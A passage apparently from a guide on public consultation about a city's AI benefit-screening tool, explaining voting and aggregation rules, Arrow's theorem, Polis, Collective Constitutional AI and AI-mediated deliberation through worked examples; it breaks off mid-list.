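Participants need more options than picking one of the two applications. The kidney surveys made people choose one patient, which makes sense when there is only one kidney, but the city doesn't have to investigate either application. It could add "unsure", "both equally", "neither" and "the city shouldn't rank applications this way". These answers mean different things, and the basic Bradley-Terry formula can't represent any of them, so the city should count and publish them separately. The last answer is the no-build option, and if 40% of applicants choose it, the weights describe only how the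 other 60% would run the tool.

The city should also show people their models before using them, as Lee and colleagues did. The resident in the example could read that, in her answers, a missing document counts as much as €150 of unexplained deposits. She could then see a few decisions that follow from this, and correct the weights or withdraw the model. A mismatch between the model and a person's own description of their priorities doesn't prove that the model is wrong. In the study of 404 people, some of the most consistent participants said that they used more features than their choices showed. People who find a mismatch might want to change their description, their weights or both.

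Finally, the city should ask for reasons, at least on the repeated pairs and whenever someone changes an answer. A text box costs little, and the city could follow up with short interviews of a few participants, since interviewing everyone would be expensive. Suppose a resident switches because she realises that the benefits office itself often loses the missing document. She has changed her mind for a good reason, and the city has learned about a problem that it should fix whether or not it builds the tool.

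## Combining individual judgements into a collective result

Once residents have ranked the options or compared pairs of applications, the city has hundreds of conflicting judgements. It needs an aggregation rule, such as a majority vote, to combine them into one result. The same judgements can lead the city to build the benefit-screening tool under one rule and reject it under another.

### One set of ballots, three winners

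Suppose 100 residents consider four options:

- **A:** the tool decides which applications to investigate.
- **B:** the tool flags applications and a caseworker reviews each flag.
- **C:** the city uses AI only to help applicants, for example by pointing out a missing document before they submit the form.
- **N:** the city uses no AI.

Each resident ranks the options and also marks the ones they would accept.

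| Residents | Ranking, best to worst | Options they approve |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | A, B, C, N | A, B, C |
| 25 | B, C, A, N | B, C |
| 30 | N, C, B, A | N, C |

Three common rules give three different winners.

| Option | First choices | Borda points | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **45** | 160 | 45 |
| B | 25 | **195** | 70 |
| C | 0 | 155 | **100** |
| N | 30 | 90 | 30 |

Under plurality, the option with the most first choices wins, so the city would adopt fully automated screening (A). Option A would also win a runoff between the top two, A and N, by 70 to 30. But 55 residents prefer B to A.

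The Borda count, which WeBuildAI used to combine its participants' models, uses whole rankings. With four options, a resident's first choice gets three points, the second two, the third one and the last none. Option B, which 45 residents rank second, 25 first and 30 third, gets 45 × 2 + 25 × 3 + 30 × 1 = 195 points and wins.

Approval voting counts how many people accept each option. Everyone approves of C, although it is nobody's first choice. A threshold rule passes every option that reaches a fixed share of approvals. At 50%, B and C would pass, and at 75% only C would.

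Approvals are probably the most useful of these counts for a tool that people can't opt out of, because they show how many people would have to live with something they reject. But C also has a drawback, since 70 of the 100 residents prefer B.

B also beats every other option head to head, which makes it the Condorcet winner. The Borda and Condorcet winners can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters in which one candidate wins the Borda count by 44 points to 38 but loses to the runner-up head to head, by 11 votes to 10. Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet started the argument in the 18th century over which of the two should win, and it is still unsettled.

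**Whoever writes the ballot can also change the winner.** Suppose officials who want A add a fifth option, A2, the same automated screening on slower computers, and everyone ranks it just below A. With five options, each Borda ballot gives four points to the first choice, down to zero for the last. A now beats B by 260 to 250, even though no resident has changed their mind about A and B.

Baumeister and colleagues point out that the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback is equivalent to a Borda count of the evaluators' preferences, so near-copies of an answer can distort its result too.

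### What Arrow's theorem does and does not imply

The city can't avoid all such problems by finding a better way to combine rankings, because of the theorem that Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. It concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that such a rule might reasonably meet:

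- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- There is no dictator, meaning one person whose strict preferences always prevail.
- The collective order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. The Borda count fails the last condition, as the example of A2 shows. Pairwise majority voting meets the last condition but fails the second, because it can produce a cycle.

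Majority preferences among three of the city's options can form a cycle. A third of residents might rank them A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds would then prefer A to B, two-thirds would prefer B to C, and two-thirds would prefer C to A. Whichever of the three the city picks, two-thirds of residents would rather have a different one.

The order of voting then decides the outcome. If the council puts A against B and then the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C and then puts the winner against A, A wins.

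Some scholars, following the political scientist William Riker, conclude that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Their critics reply that nobody should expect a rule to meet all five conditions, and they seem to be right in the city's case. Under the theorem, no rule works for every possible set of rankings, but many sets cause no trouble, including the 100 residents' rankings, which contain no cycle.

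The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings. Approvals add information that rankings lack, because they show which options each person finds acceptable. The encyclopedia describes graded ballots as a way to avoid the theorem for a similar reason.

A cycle also doesn't show that people's differences are irreconcilable, since everyone in the example might be content with any of the three options. But officials who get a result from one voting rule can't honestly present it as simply what the public wants. They should announce the rule, and their reasons for choosing it, before anyone votes.

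### Collective consent

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask which options a society should consent to, given everyone's rankings and approvals, whereas most voting rules choose a winner. All, some or none of the options may pass, and someone else then chooses among those that do. They give three reasons for ruling an option out: too few people approve it, it disproportionately burdens a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

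A threshold rule accepts an option only if a large enough share of voters approves it. Dong and colleagues suggest that some decisions might need 90% approval and others only 40%. They prove that threshold rules are the only ones that judge each option independently of the others and meet a few basic conditions, such as treating all voters alike.

But a threshold doesn't distinguish 30 people who mildly dislike an option for unrelated reasons from 30 who all rank it last. To protect united minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt a 1981 idea by the economist Hervé Moulin into what they call the **disapproval veto core**. A group can block an option if nobody in the group approves it and

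share of all options that everyone in the group prefers to it > 1 − (group size ÷ number of voters)

The veto core is the set of options that no group can block. A group can block an option if the share of all options that its members unanimously prefer to it is greater than 1 minus the group's share of residents. For the 30 residents who want no AI, this threshold is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. They all prefer three of the four options (0.75) to A, so they can block A. They all prefer only two (0.50) to B, so they can't block B, although none of them approves it.

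The 70 residents who want the tool and rank N last can also form a blocking coalition against N, because 0.75 is greater than 0.30. Nobody can block C, which everyone approves. The veto core therefore contains B and C.

Roughly, a group with 30% of the voters can rule out the 30% of options it likes least, which here means one of the four. If the 30 residents pretended that B was their last choice, they could block B, but A would then pass. Moulin showed that groups can't have more than this proportional power without sometimes ruling out every option.

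For Dong and colleagues, the last reason, that a better option exists, is simplest to apply when some options have unanimous approval. Only those options should then pass, which leaves C in the example. Otherwise, they compare options in pairs and ignore anyone who accepts both. In the example, 70 residents prefer B to C but accept both, so their preference doesn't count and C beats B by 30 to 0.

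The veto core has weaknesses too. It can pass options that hardly anyone approves if the people who reject them have little else in common. It can also be manipulated by adding A2, the slower copy of A. With five options on the ballot, the 30 residents prefer only three of them to A. That share, 0.60, is below the 0.70 needed to block A, so A now passes, although the residents can still block A2.

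Dong and colleagues' preferred version, the **approval-weighted veto core**, fixes both problems in this example. It divides the size of the blocking group by the number of people who approve the option, not by the number of voters:

group size ÷ number who approve the option > 1 − share of all options that everyone in the group prefers to it

An option now needs approval from at least half of the voters to pass, so A fails whether or not A2 is on the ballot. Small minorities get only slightly more power than before, and larger ones get considerably more. For example, 34 residents could block an option they ranked third out of four if the other 66 approved it. Under the basic veto core, only a majority could block that option.

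The researchers tested the rules on five datasets. One of them, CoVal, contains 319 cases in which people ranked four AI-generated answers to an ethical question and could flag any of them as unacceptable. In 50 of these cases, a simple majority threshold passed an answer that the veto core would have blocked. In 52, the basic veto core passed an answer that fewer than half of the people approved. The approval-weighted veto core did neither in any of the 319 cases.

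These tests show that the differences between the rules matter in realistic cases, but they don't show that people would find the results legitimate. In the 60 kidney-allocation cases, which use data from Keswani and colleagues, nobody said which patients were acceptable. The researchers assumed that a person approves any patient who gets a positive score under that person's estimated weights. They also assumed that people vote honestly.

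### When some people accept no version of the tool

Now suppose the 30 residents who want no AI decide they can't accept C either. Their ranking stays the same, but they approve only N. C falls to 70 approvals, which ties it with B.

At a 75% threshold no option passes, including N, which has only 30 approvals, so the result doesn't settle whether the city should stop the project. If officials had announced that the tool needs 75% approval to go ahead, the project would end, even though 70% of residents accept a version of it. Without an announced rule, officials could treat the empty result as permission to do what they like. The city should therefore decide before the vote what happens if no option passes.

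The veto core still contains B and C. The 30 can't block C because they prefer only N to it, and 0.25 is well below 0.70. The same residents can defeat every form of AI under the threshold but only A under the veto core. Even under the threshold, a group of 25 couldn't stop an option that everyone else approved, so a few votes can determine whether a minority can block every form of AI or none. Whether a minority should have a veto at all is a moral question outside the scope of these formulas.

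Leaving N off the ballot would hide the 30 residents' refusal. They would rank the remaining options C, B, A, and C would rise from no first choices to 30. Officials could then report that AI helping applicants is the first choice of nearly a third of residents, even though those residents don't want it.

An approval ballot would preserve some evidence of the refusal, because these 30 people would leave it blank. But if the city discards blank ballots as spoiled, B and C will each have the approval of all 70 remaining voters, and support will look unanimous in the report. The city should keep N on the ballot and publish the number of blank ballots.

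### One rule for thousands of decisions

The city may also want to combine the weights it learned from pairwise comparisons into a single scoring rule for all applications. Averaging them is the obvious method, but *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer et al., 2026) shows that it can leave a minority with almost no influence, no matter how many decisions the city makes.

Suppose 70% of residents want to investigate large deposits first, and 30% want the reverse. If the two groups' weights are equal in size, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in the majority's favour. Only the order of the scores matters, so the resulting rule ranks every pair of applications as the majority would, against the minority's preference.

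Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean. A set of weights has a direction, like an arrow on a map, and the smaller the angle between two arrows, the more often they rank a pair of applications the same way. The angular mean is the direction with the smallest sum of squared angles to everyone's arrows, counting each group in proportion to its size. In the example, the two groups' arrows are 180 degrees apart. The angular mean lies 54 degrees from the majority's arrow and 126 degrees from the minority's, and it agrees with the majority on about 70% of pairs and with the minority on about 30%.

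The proof that every group gets at least its proportional share assumes that cases are spread evenly in all directions, but real applications may not be. The rule can also be hard to defend. When two groups want exactly opposite things, it can move partly towards the minority only by giving weight to a feature that neither group cares about. In the example, that feature would count for more than deposits, which would not be an adequate reason to give an applicant who asked why the city was investigating her.

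The choice of rule may not matter much in practice. On the original data from the Moral Machine, the kidney surveys and WeBuildAI, people's weights were similar enough that every rule the researchers tried gave all groups their share. The rules' results differed clearly only after the researchers selected participants who disagreed more. So the city should check how much its residents' weights differ, and consider the angular mean only if they differ a lot.

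### How Polis finds agreement between opposed groups

The methods described so far need a fixed list of options. Polis, an open-source platform that became well known through a Taiwanese consultation on regulating Uber, lets participants add to the list. Organisers start with a few short statements, such as "A caseworker should speak to every applicant before a payment stops". Participants vote agree, disagree or pass on each statement they see, and can submit their own for others to vote on.

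The software then sorts participants into groups by how they voted. According to *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026), it first fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement, then reduces the table of votes to a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike are close together, and finally divides the map into clusters.

Polis looks for statements that opposed groups agree on by estimating the chance that a random member of each group would agree, then multiplying these estimates together. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the estimate for each group as (agreements + 1) ÷ (votes + 2), which prevents a statement with only one or two votes from getting an extreme score.

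Suppose Polis divides the 100 residents into a group of 70 who broadly want the tool and a group of 30 who don't, and everyone votes on both of these statements.

| Statement | Group of 70 | Group of 30 | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool should flag applications for caseworkers | 68 agree | 8 agree | 76% | 0.96 × 0.28 = 0.27 |
| No payment should stop before a caseworker speaks to the applicant | 52 agree | 24 agree | 76% | 0.74 × 0.78 = 0.58 |

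An ordinary poll would show equal support for the two statements. The Polis score shows that only the second has support on both sides, which makes it a better starting point for a compromise. Even a small group can give a statement a low score if all its members oppose it.

However, the score depends heavily on how the software draws the groups. If the votes were the same but the software had produced two groups of 50, with 38 people in each agreeing to the first statement, that statement would have scored 0.56. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, acknowledges this sensitivity.

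The opinion groups that Polis reports are fairly uncertain. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with more than six million votes. The software always divides participants into two to five groups, so it can't report that they form a single group. It also builds each new grouping on the previous one, so the result depends partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, the result matched the reported number in only 70 of 112 conversations.

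Missing votes are another problem. In conversations where organisers let in many new statements, the median participant voted on only about 15% of the available statements. The software fills in the missing votes with averages, so much of the map in such a conversation is based on those averages.

Polis also shows some statements more often than others, favouring new statements, those that separate the groups and those that people agree with. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, a statement with ten agreements gets 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one with ten disagreements. A bug switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026. When the weighting is on, a statement such as "The city should not score applicants at all" could largely disappear from view if the first few people to see it disagreed.

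A city that uses Polis should therefore include the no-build option in its opening statements and check how many people saw it. It should also follow Gelauff's advice to rerun the analysis after voting closes, and check whether the shared statements stay the same with a different number of groups. Gelauff also cites a 2024 randomised trial in which participants felt better represented by a summary based on social choice methods than by one from Polis.

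### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write rules for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting language model, which they believe was the first to be trained on principles that the public had chosen together. They used Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution.

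The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. The researchers supplied 21 opening statements, and the participants added 1,127 of their own and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, 275 remained.

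Polis found two opinion groups. The researchers ranked the statements by the product of the two groups' agreement rates and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% agreement in each group. The second statement in the city's example would have fallen well short.

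They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for instance, became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

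Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, such as disability, and did about as well as the other model in language and mathematics. But its answers to political survey questions matched Americans' answers slightly less well, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion.

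The project showed that a developer could turn public input into a working model without making it less capable. It provided less evidence that the model does what the public wanted, because the researchers had no direct measure of how well a model follows its constitution. They also left conflicts between principles to the model. For example, participants never said how a chatbot should choose when being as helpful as possible conflicts with being careful about uncertain information.

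The participants also couldn't reject the project. Their instructions said the process would produce rules for training a chatbot, and the researchers removed statements that a constitution couldn't put into effect, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. An objection to having the chatbot at all would have been unusable for the same reason.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process more participatory than leaving the principles to a developer, but also "a kind of rule by the majority". That criticism is only partly fair, because a united minority could block a statement if Polis recognised it as a group, which a plain majority vote would not allow. But a minority scattered across both groups had no such protection, since a principle could enter the constitution even if up to about 15% of each group rejected it.

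More recent projects also collect more specific judgements. CoVal participants reacted to particular answers and could call them unacceptable. Unlike votes on general principles, these judgements at least show researchers which answers people reject outright.

### Treating the AI system itself as a voting rule

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that people should be able to judge a finished AI system by the same standards as a voting rule. A social choice function takes people's preferences and selects an outcome. An AI system takes an input X and produces an output Y. If it also takes account of the stated preferences P₁ to Pₙ of n stakeholders, then

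f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

For any fixed input, this is a social choice function. In the city's case, X would be a batch of applications, each P would be one resident's priorities, and Y would be the list of cases to investigate.

This view lets researchers turn the conditions that good voting rules meet into tests of AI systems. One such condition, participation, is that nobody should get a worse outcome by stating their preferences than by staying silent. The city could run the tool on past files with and without applicants' input, and count how often the input made the result worse by the applicants' own standards. Bachmann and colleagues suggest measuring rates like this because AI systems are too complex and unpredictable for anyone to prove that they always meet a condition.

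Anonymity, the condition that a system treat all stakeholders alike, is of limited use because a tool that ignores everyone would meet it. Anonymity may also be the wrong aim for benefit screening, since applicants have more at stake than other residents.

Most AI systems today have no input for stakeholders' preferences, so the argument is mainly a proposal for how to build and audit future ones. It does not address whether a system should exist, because the preferences in the formula concern only the system's outputs. Bachmann and colleagues therefore make authorisation a separate decision that comes first in any project. It could be a yes-or-no vote, or stakeholders could agree in advance on standards that the finished system must meet before anyone uses it.

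Procedures based on the median can combine different opinions on a numerical standard without letting a few extreme answers shift the result much. Suppose that, of 100 city residents, 45 would accept a tool that wrongly flags up to 10% of honest applicants, 25 would accept up to 5%, and 30 would accept no wrongful flags. The median, 5%, is a reasonable compromise between people who disagree about the number, but it also treats the 30 residents who nearly refused the tool as if they had consented to a 5% error rate. The city should ask residents whether the tool is acceptable at all before asking what error rate they would accept.

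### The objection that counting discards reasons

Critics object that aggregation counts what people prefer and ignores why, which is true of all the rules described here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in Arrow's framework, people's motives, their rights and equality between them affect the result only as far as they affect someone's ranking.

As with the city's three-option questionnaire, people can vote the same way for different reasons that their ballots don't show. A cheaper contract might satisfy someone who opposes the tool because they think it costs too much, but not someone who opposes it because a similar tool once stopped their payments by mistake.

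Most supporters of these methods don't claim that counting is enough. Bachmann and colleagues say they don't want to reduce democracy to aggregating preferences, and expect people will often need to deliberate before they vote. According to the Computational Democracy Project, organisers usually pass both the shared and divisive statements from Polis to stakeholders or decision-makers for discussion.

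Groups that discuss their reasons still need a rule for combining their judgements. The Australian jury on AI in health care, for example, voted on its recommendations. Votes are counted without regard to the reasons behind them, which can protect people, because an applicant who struggles to explain her objection has the same vote as a lawyer who argues well.

The objection is therefore a good argument against relying on a count alone, but a weak one against counting at all. Dong and colleagues designed their rules so that the city can always identify the voters or better options that caused an exclusion. If 30 residents block A, the city knows whom to ask for their reasons. If most of them fear that payments will be wrongly stopped, the city could offer a new version of B in which no payment stops until a caseworker has spoken to the applicant, and then hold another vote.

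Rights need to be handled separately from the vote. If automated screening would unlawfully discriminate against disabled applicants, the city should take it off the ballot, no matter how many residents approve of it.

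## Choosing a method and combining several

Officials can use the three methods to answer different questions about the benefit-screening tool. Few cities can afford all three, so officials need to know what they would lose by leaving one out.

### The three methods compared

An asterisk marks the cells that rest mainly on judgement. The others rest on published figures, experiments or the way the method works.

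| | Deliberative forum | Citizen panel | Computational social choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Support for each proposal before and after discussion | Recommendations with reasons | A ranking, a scoring rule or a set of acceptable options |
| People heard | Usually 200 to 1,500 | 12 to 50 | A few dozen to millions |
| Time per person | About 10 hours over two days | Three to five days, sometimes spread over weeks | Minutes, or several hours if people check their own models |
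| Cost | High in person, lower online* | €50,000–100,000 locally, €2–5 million for a national assembly | Perhaps €25,000–50,000* |
| Are reasons recorded? | Only in transcripts | Yes | Only if the survey asks for them |
| Would a repeat give the same result? | Probably, for overall averages | Often for broad conditions, less often for close choices | Always with the same ballots and rule, but people may answer differently next time |
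| How a sponsor can steer it | Wording of proposals, briefing | Remit, choice of witnesses | List of options, choice of rule |
| What happens to a dissenting minority | Its size is visible unless the organisers publish only averages* | Its reasons are visible if a member holds the view and the report includes dissent* | Its size is visible if the organisers publish the counts, but some rules give it no influence* |

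A citizens' jury usually has 12 to 24 members and lasts three to five days, according to *Do consumer voices in health‐care citizens' juries matter?*. The 10-hour figure for a forum comes from *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance*, which covers deliberative polls in six countries.

The cost figures come from *When Digital Mass Participation Meets Citizen Deliberation*, a study of energy policy in a Dutch municipality. They are only a rough guide for the city. The panel costs are for climate assemblies of 20 to 250 people, so a panel of 30 should cost less than most of them. The online figure is for consultations in which people spend 20 to 40 minutes weighing policy options, which only resembles comparing pairs of applications.

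The best evidence that a forum would give the same result twice comes from a Finnish trial described in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026). Researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on Stanford's video platform with automated moderation. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. The evidence for panels is mixed, since the Manchester and Coventry juries agreed on three uses of AI but not on recruitment.

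Sponsors have many ways to influence a panel. At the French climate assembly, a representative of the ecology ministry spoke for 50 minutes, while one from a non-governmental organisation spoke for five, according to the Dutch study. Sponsors can also ignore the result. President Macron had promised to send the assembly's proposals to parliament "without filter", but the government adopted only 10% of them unchanged, modified 37% and rejected 53%.

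The row on minorities is a judgement because much depends on what the organisers publish. But panels don't always smooth over disagreement. *A citizens' jury on euthanasia/assisted dying* describes a New Zealand jury whose members gave a range of reasons for their positions and became more polarised as they deliberated.

### When two methods answer the same question

The city could skip the panel if a cheap survey gave the same answer. The two methods gave nearly the same answer when Australian researchers studied which patients should get weight-loss surgery first. The researchers put the question to two citizens' juries and asked 1,994 members of the public to choose between pairs of imaginary patients. The juries and the public agreed that the main considerations were commitment to a healthier lifestyle, the severity of the obesity, and whether the patient already had a related illness.

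The jurors also completed the survey before and after deliberating. Beforehand, their ranking of priorities matched the public's. Afterwards, existing illness had moved above very severe obesity. The two juries' recommendations differed from each other about as much as they differed from the survey, so the panels added little to the ranking. But one jury also gave an answer that the survey had no way to record, saying that age could serve as a temporary criterion while demand was high and asking for a review after five years.

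On other questions, a survey would have been badly misleading. *Involving a Citizens’ Jury in Decisions on Individual Screening for Prostate Cancer* describes a jury that considered whether a national health service should offer a blood test to men aged 55 to 69. Before the meeting, most jurors favoured the test, including all the men. After two days of evidence and discussion, only 12% of the men still did, and the jury advised against it. Part of the change may have occurred because the organisers asked jurors to consider the common interest and not just their own.

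Even a little information can change people's views. *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* cites work by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, that compared a survey of 2,017 people with 16 focus groups on the commercial use of data. People in the focus groups changed their minds after learning slightly more about how organisations use data.

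Screening benefit applications for fraud is probably more like the prostate test than the surgery queue. Most residents can judge whether a sick patient should go first, but few have had reason to think about how many honest applicants a fraud score would flag. The city should therefore not rely on a survey of residents who haven't been briefed.

Different methods can also produce the same main answer but different objections. Frost, Aquino and colleagues report in *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* that Australian dialogue groups supported AI in health care under certain conditions, as the Australian jury did. The jury's conditions were mostly about testing and oversight, whereas the dialogue groups opposed any use that limits patients' contact with doctors or takes decisions away from health professionals. Some of the same researchers ran both projects,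 so the agreement is weaker evidence than if separate teams had run them.

### Useful sequences

For most projects, the best order is to find the options and objections (e.g. through interviews or a panel), then measure how common they are (e.g. with a forum or vote), then discuss what the results mean (e.g. in another panel).

Suppose applicants say in interviews that they fear the city's tool will flag people with irregular earnings every month. No official had thought of this, so it would not have appeared on a ballot. The city then adds it to a vote, and 15% of all residents but 60% of applicants say this flagging would make the tool unacceptable. The vote shows that the objection is common among the people the tool affects, but not whether a change to the tool would satisfy them. A second panel, with extra seats for applicants, can consider whether exempting people who have declared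 irregular earnings would be enough.

The Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân used this order to plan its energy policy. A first group of residents helped develop six options, such as letting villages generate their own power or concentrating wind and solar farms in a few places. The wider public then divided points among the options online, and a second group of residents interpreted the results and wrote recommendations.

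Some online participants complained that the questions were too hard for residents who knew little about energy. Adding no more wind or solar power was not one of the six options, so people who wanted that could not show it when dividing their points. The city should check that the no-build option is kept at every step.

Organisers can also start with a vote, so that workshops don't spend hours on points everyone accepts. Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, describe a consultation on regulating AI that Taiwan's vTaiwan project held in December 2024. The organisers used Polis to map opinions and find the statements that divided people, then held workshops where participants could see how positions shifted as they talked.

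In 2024, 37 randomly selected residents of Winterthur, Switzerland, decided how to divide 381,500 francs of arts funding. They first voted online on 56 shortlisted projects. At the final meeting, they talked first in groups of people who had voted alike, so that those with niche interests could develop a case, and then in mixed groups.

The Winterthur members also chose how much to leave to an algorithm. They allocated half of the budget using the Method of Equal Shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the money and spends it only on projects that person voted for. The algorithm selected 18 projects, and the members chose 17 by discussion with the other half. This approach works better for a budget, which people can divide, than for a decision on whether to score applicants at all.

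Starting with a vote makes sense when the city already has a good list of options. If it doesn't, the vote will only measure support for the options officials thought of. An objection can also disappear when someone rewrites it as a ballot option. For example, "I don't want a computer judging me" can easily become "The tool should be transparent". The people who raised an objection should approve its wording before the vote.

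### AI mediators

Combining methods takes time. Public consultation on how to allocate donated kidneys in the United States took 20 years, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). The paper also discusses what James Fishkin called a trilemma, the difficulty of including everyone, treating them equally and having them think carefully all at once. A referendum does the first two, and a deliberative poll, which Fishkin invented, does the last two. Several research groups hope AI can make all three possible at once.

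The best-tested attempt is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In the experiments by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, small groups, typically of five people, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Participants never spoke to each other directly. Each question took about 15 minutes and went as follows:

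1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements. Another predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose which drafts to show.
3. Participants ranked these drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
4. The system used the criticisms to write new versions, which participants also ranked.
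5. Participants chose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers trained one member of each of 75 groups to write the statement and offered them a bonus for success. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the system would do better than a professional.

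The groups also became less divided. The gap between the shares of members on the larger and smaller sides of an issue grew by about eight percentage points on average. In a five-person group, a 3–2 split becomes 4–1 when one member changes sides, which widens the gap by 40 points, so the average effect was roughly equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth discussion. Groups that only read each other's opinions did not converge. However, opinions also converged when participants preferred the human's statement, so the benefit may come from the procedure rather than the AI.

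Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. The system's first statements gave their views a proportionate weight of 29%, and its revised statements gave them 36%. Support still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers repeated the process with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK, over three weekly one-hour sessions. Agreement that the country should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60% to 75%, but opinion on Brexit did not change. There were no expert witnesses, so the shift came from exchanging views rather than learning new facts.

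*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several criticisms of the goal of maximising agreement, including that Habermas never argued for steering deliberation towards consensus. A common theme is that endorsement alone is a poor measure of quality, because people also need to be able to trace and contest how a system represents what they said.

This objection is serious for the city. Suppose four members of a group would accept the tool with a caseworker's check, and one doesn't want it at all. All five could sincerely endorse "No payment should stop without human review", and an official might read that as agreement to the tool. The city can reduce this risk by publishing the original opinions beside the group statement and holding a separate vote on the no-build option.

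In a 2026 review, Tessler and colleagues, who include several of the system's developers, consider how it might work for a thousand people. Participants could split into 100 groups of ten, and the system would look for common ground within each group, then between groups, then between clusters of groups. This is still a proposal, since the experiments used groups of no more than five. They warn that statements for large groups could become bland, and that it would be hard for anyone to check whether a statement reflects a thousand real opinions. The model that predicts rankings may also be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English, which could be a particular problem for benefit applicants.

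Splitting people into groups could also hide a large minority. If 30% of residents reject the tool and the groups are random, opponents will form a majority in only about five of the 100 groups. The city should have every group report its dissenting views as well as its common ground, so that those views reach later rounds.

AI can also help with simpler tasks. By the end of 2025, more than 30,000 people had used Stanford's platform, which moderates discussions but doesn't write conclusions. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an assistant that suggested better ways to word messages in divisive political chats. People whose chat partner had the assistant rated the conversation more highly, and neither person's policy positions changed. That lack of change is an advantage in a consultation, because the city wants to learn people's opinions without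 influencing them. These uses are easier to defend than letting AI summarise what people think.

### Reluctance to join AI-run deliberation

Some people may stay away if they learn that AI will run the discussion. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, described tasks such as summarising arguments and checking facts to 1,850 people in Germany. They chose at random whether to say that a human or an AI system would do each task, then asked people how interested they would be in taking part.

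Interest was 0.30 points lower for AI (the average answer was about 4), a small effect of roughly 0.15 standard deviations. People also expected AI-run discussions to be of lower quality. They were especially wary of AI that summarises or organises arguments, as the Habermas Machine does, but rated AI fact-checking about the same as human fact-checking.

Who was put off matters more than the average. People who saw large benefits and few risks in AI were about as willing to join either kind of discussion, while those who worried about AI were less willing to join an AI-run one. In a consultation about an AI tool, the worried people are the most likely to object to it. The city could therefore lose some of the tool's opponents before the first session and record more support than exists.

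The respondents were only imagining taking part. People who used the Habermas Machine liked its statements, but they had already agreed to join. The city should offer a version run by humans, tell people about any use of AI before they accept, and compare attitudes to AI between those who accept and those who decline.

### AI agents that stand in for people

Even with an AI mediator, participants have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) presents a system that reduces this work by having AI representatives deliberate for people. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of the idea in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asking 746 Americans to try three ways of dividing a budget between AI safety priorities and to rate their satisfaction out of 10.

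| Process | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| The person joins a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| An agent interviews the person, then speaks for them in a discussion with other agents | 6.9 |
| One AI system interviews the person and writes the policy alone | 6.1 |

The researchers report that being represented by an agent closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI system and taking part directly. That figure comes from a separate questionnaire, and on the ratings in the table, the agents closed only a little over half of the gap. No participants talked with other people, so the study can't show how agents compare with a citizen panel.

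Participants generally agreed that their agent represented them accurately, but one said theirs had been "steamrolled". This can happen because an agent's influence depends partly on its instructions. In almost 6,000 discussions on behalf of invented people, agents moved the final budget closer to what their person wanted when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or stated exact figures. The choice of language model also mattered. A resident who knows how to instruct an agent could therefore have more say than one who doesn't, an inequality that a good facilitator tries to prevent.

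**Simulated participants** go a step further, because they represent invented people and not someone the agent has interviewed. To validate them, researchers compare their answers with those of real people whose answers the simulation has not used. The city would need to check several things:

- whether the simulation matches the spread of opinion as well as the average, including the share who refuse the tool outright
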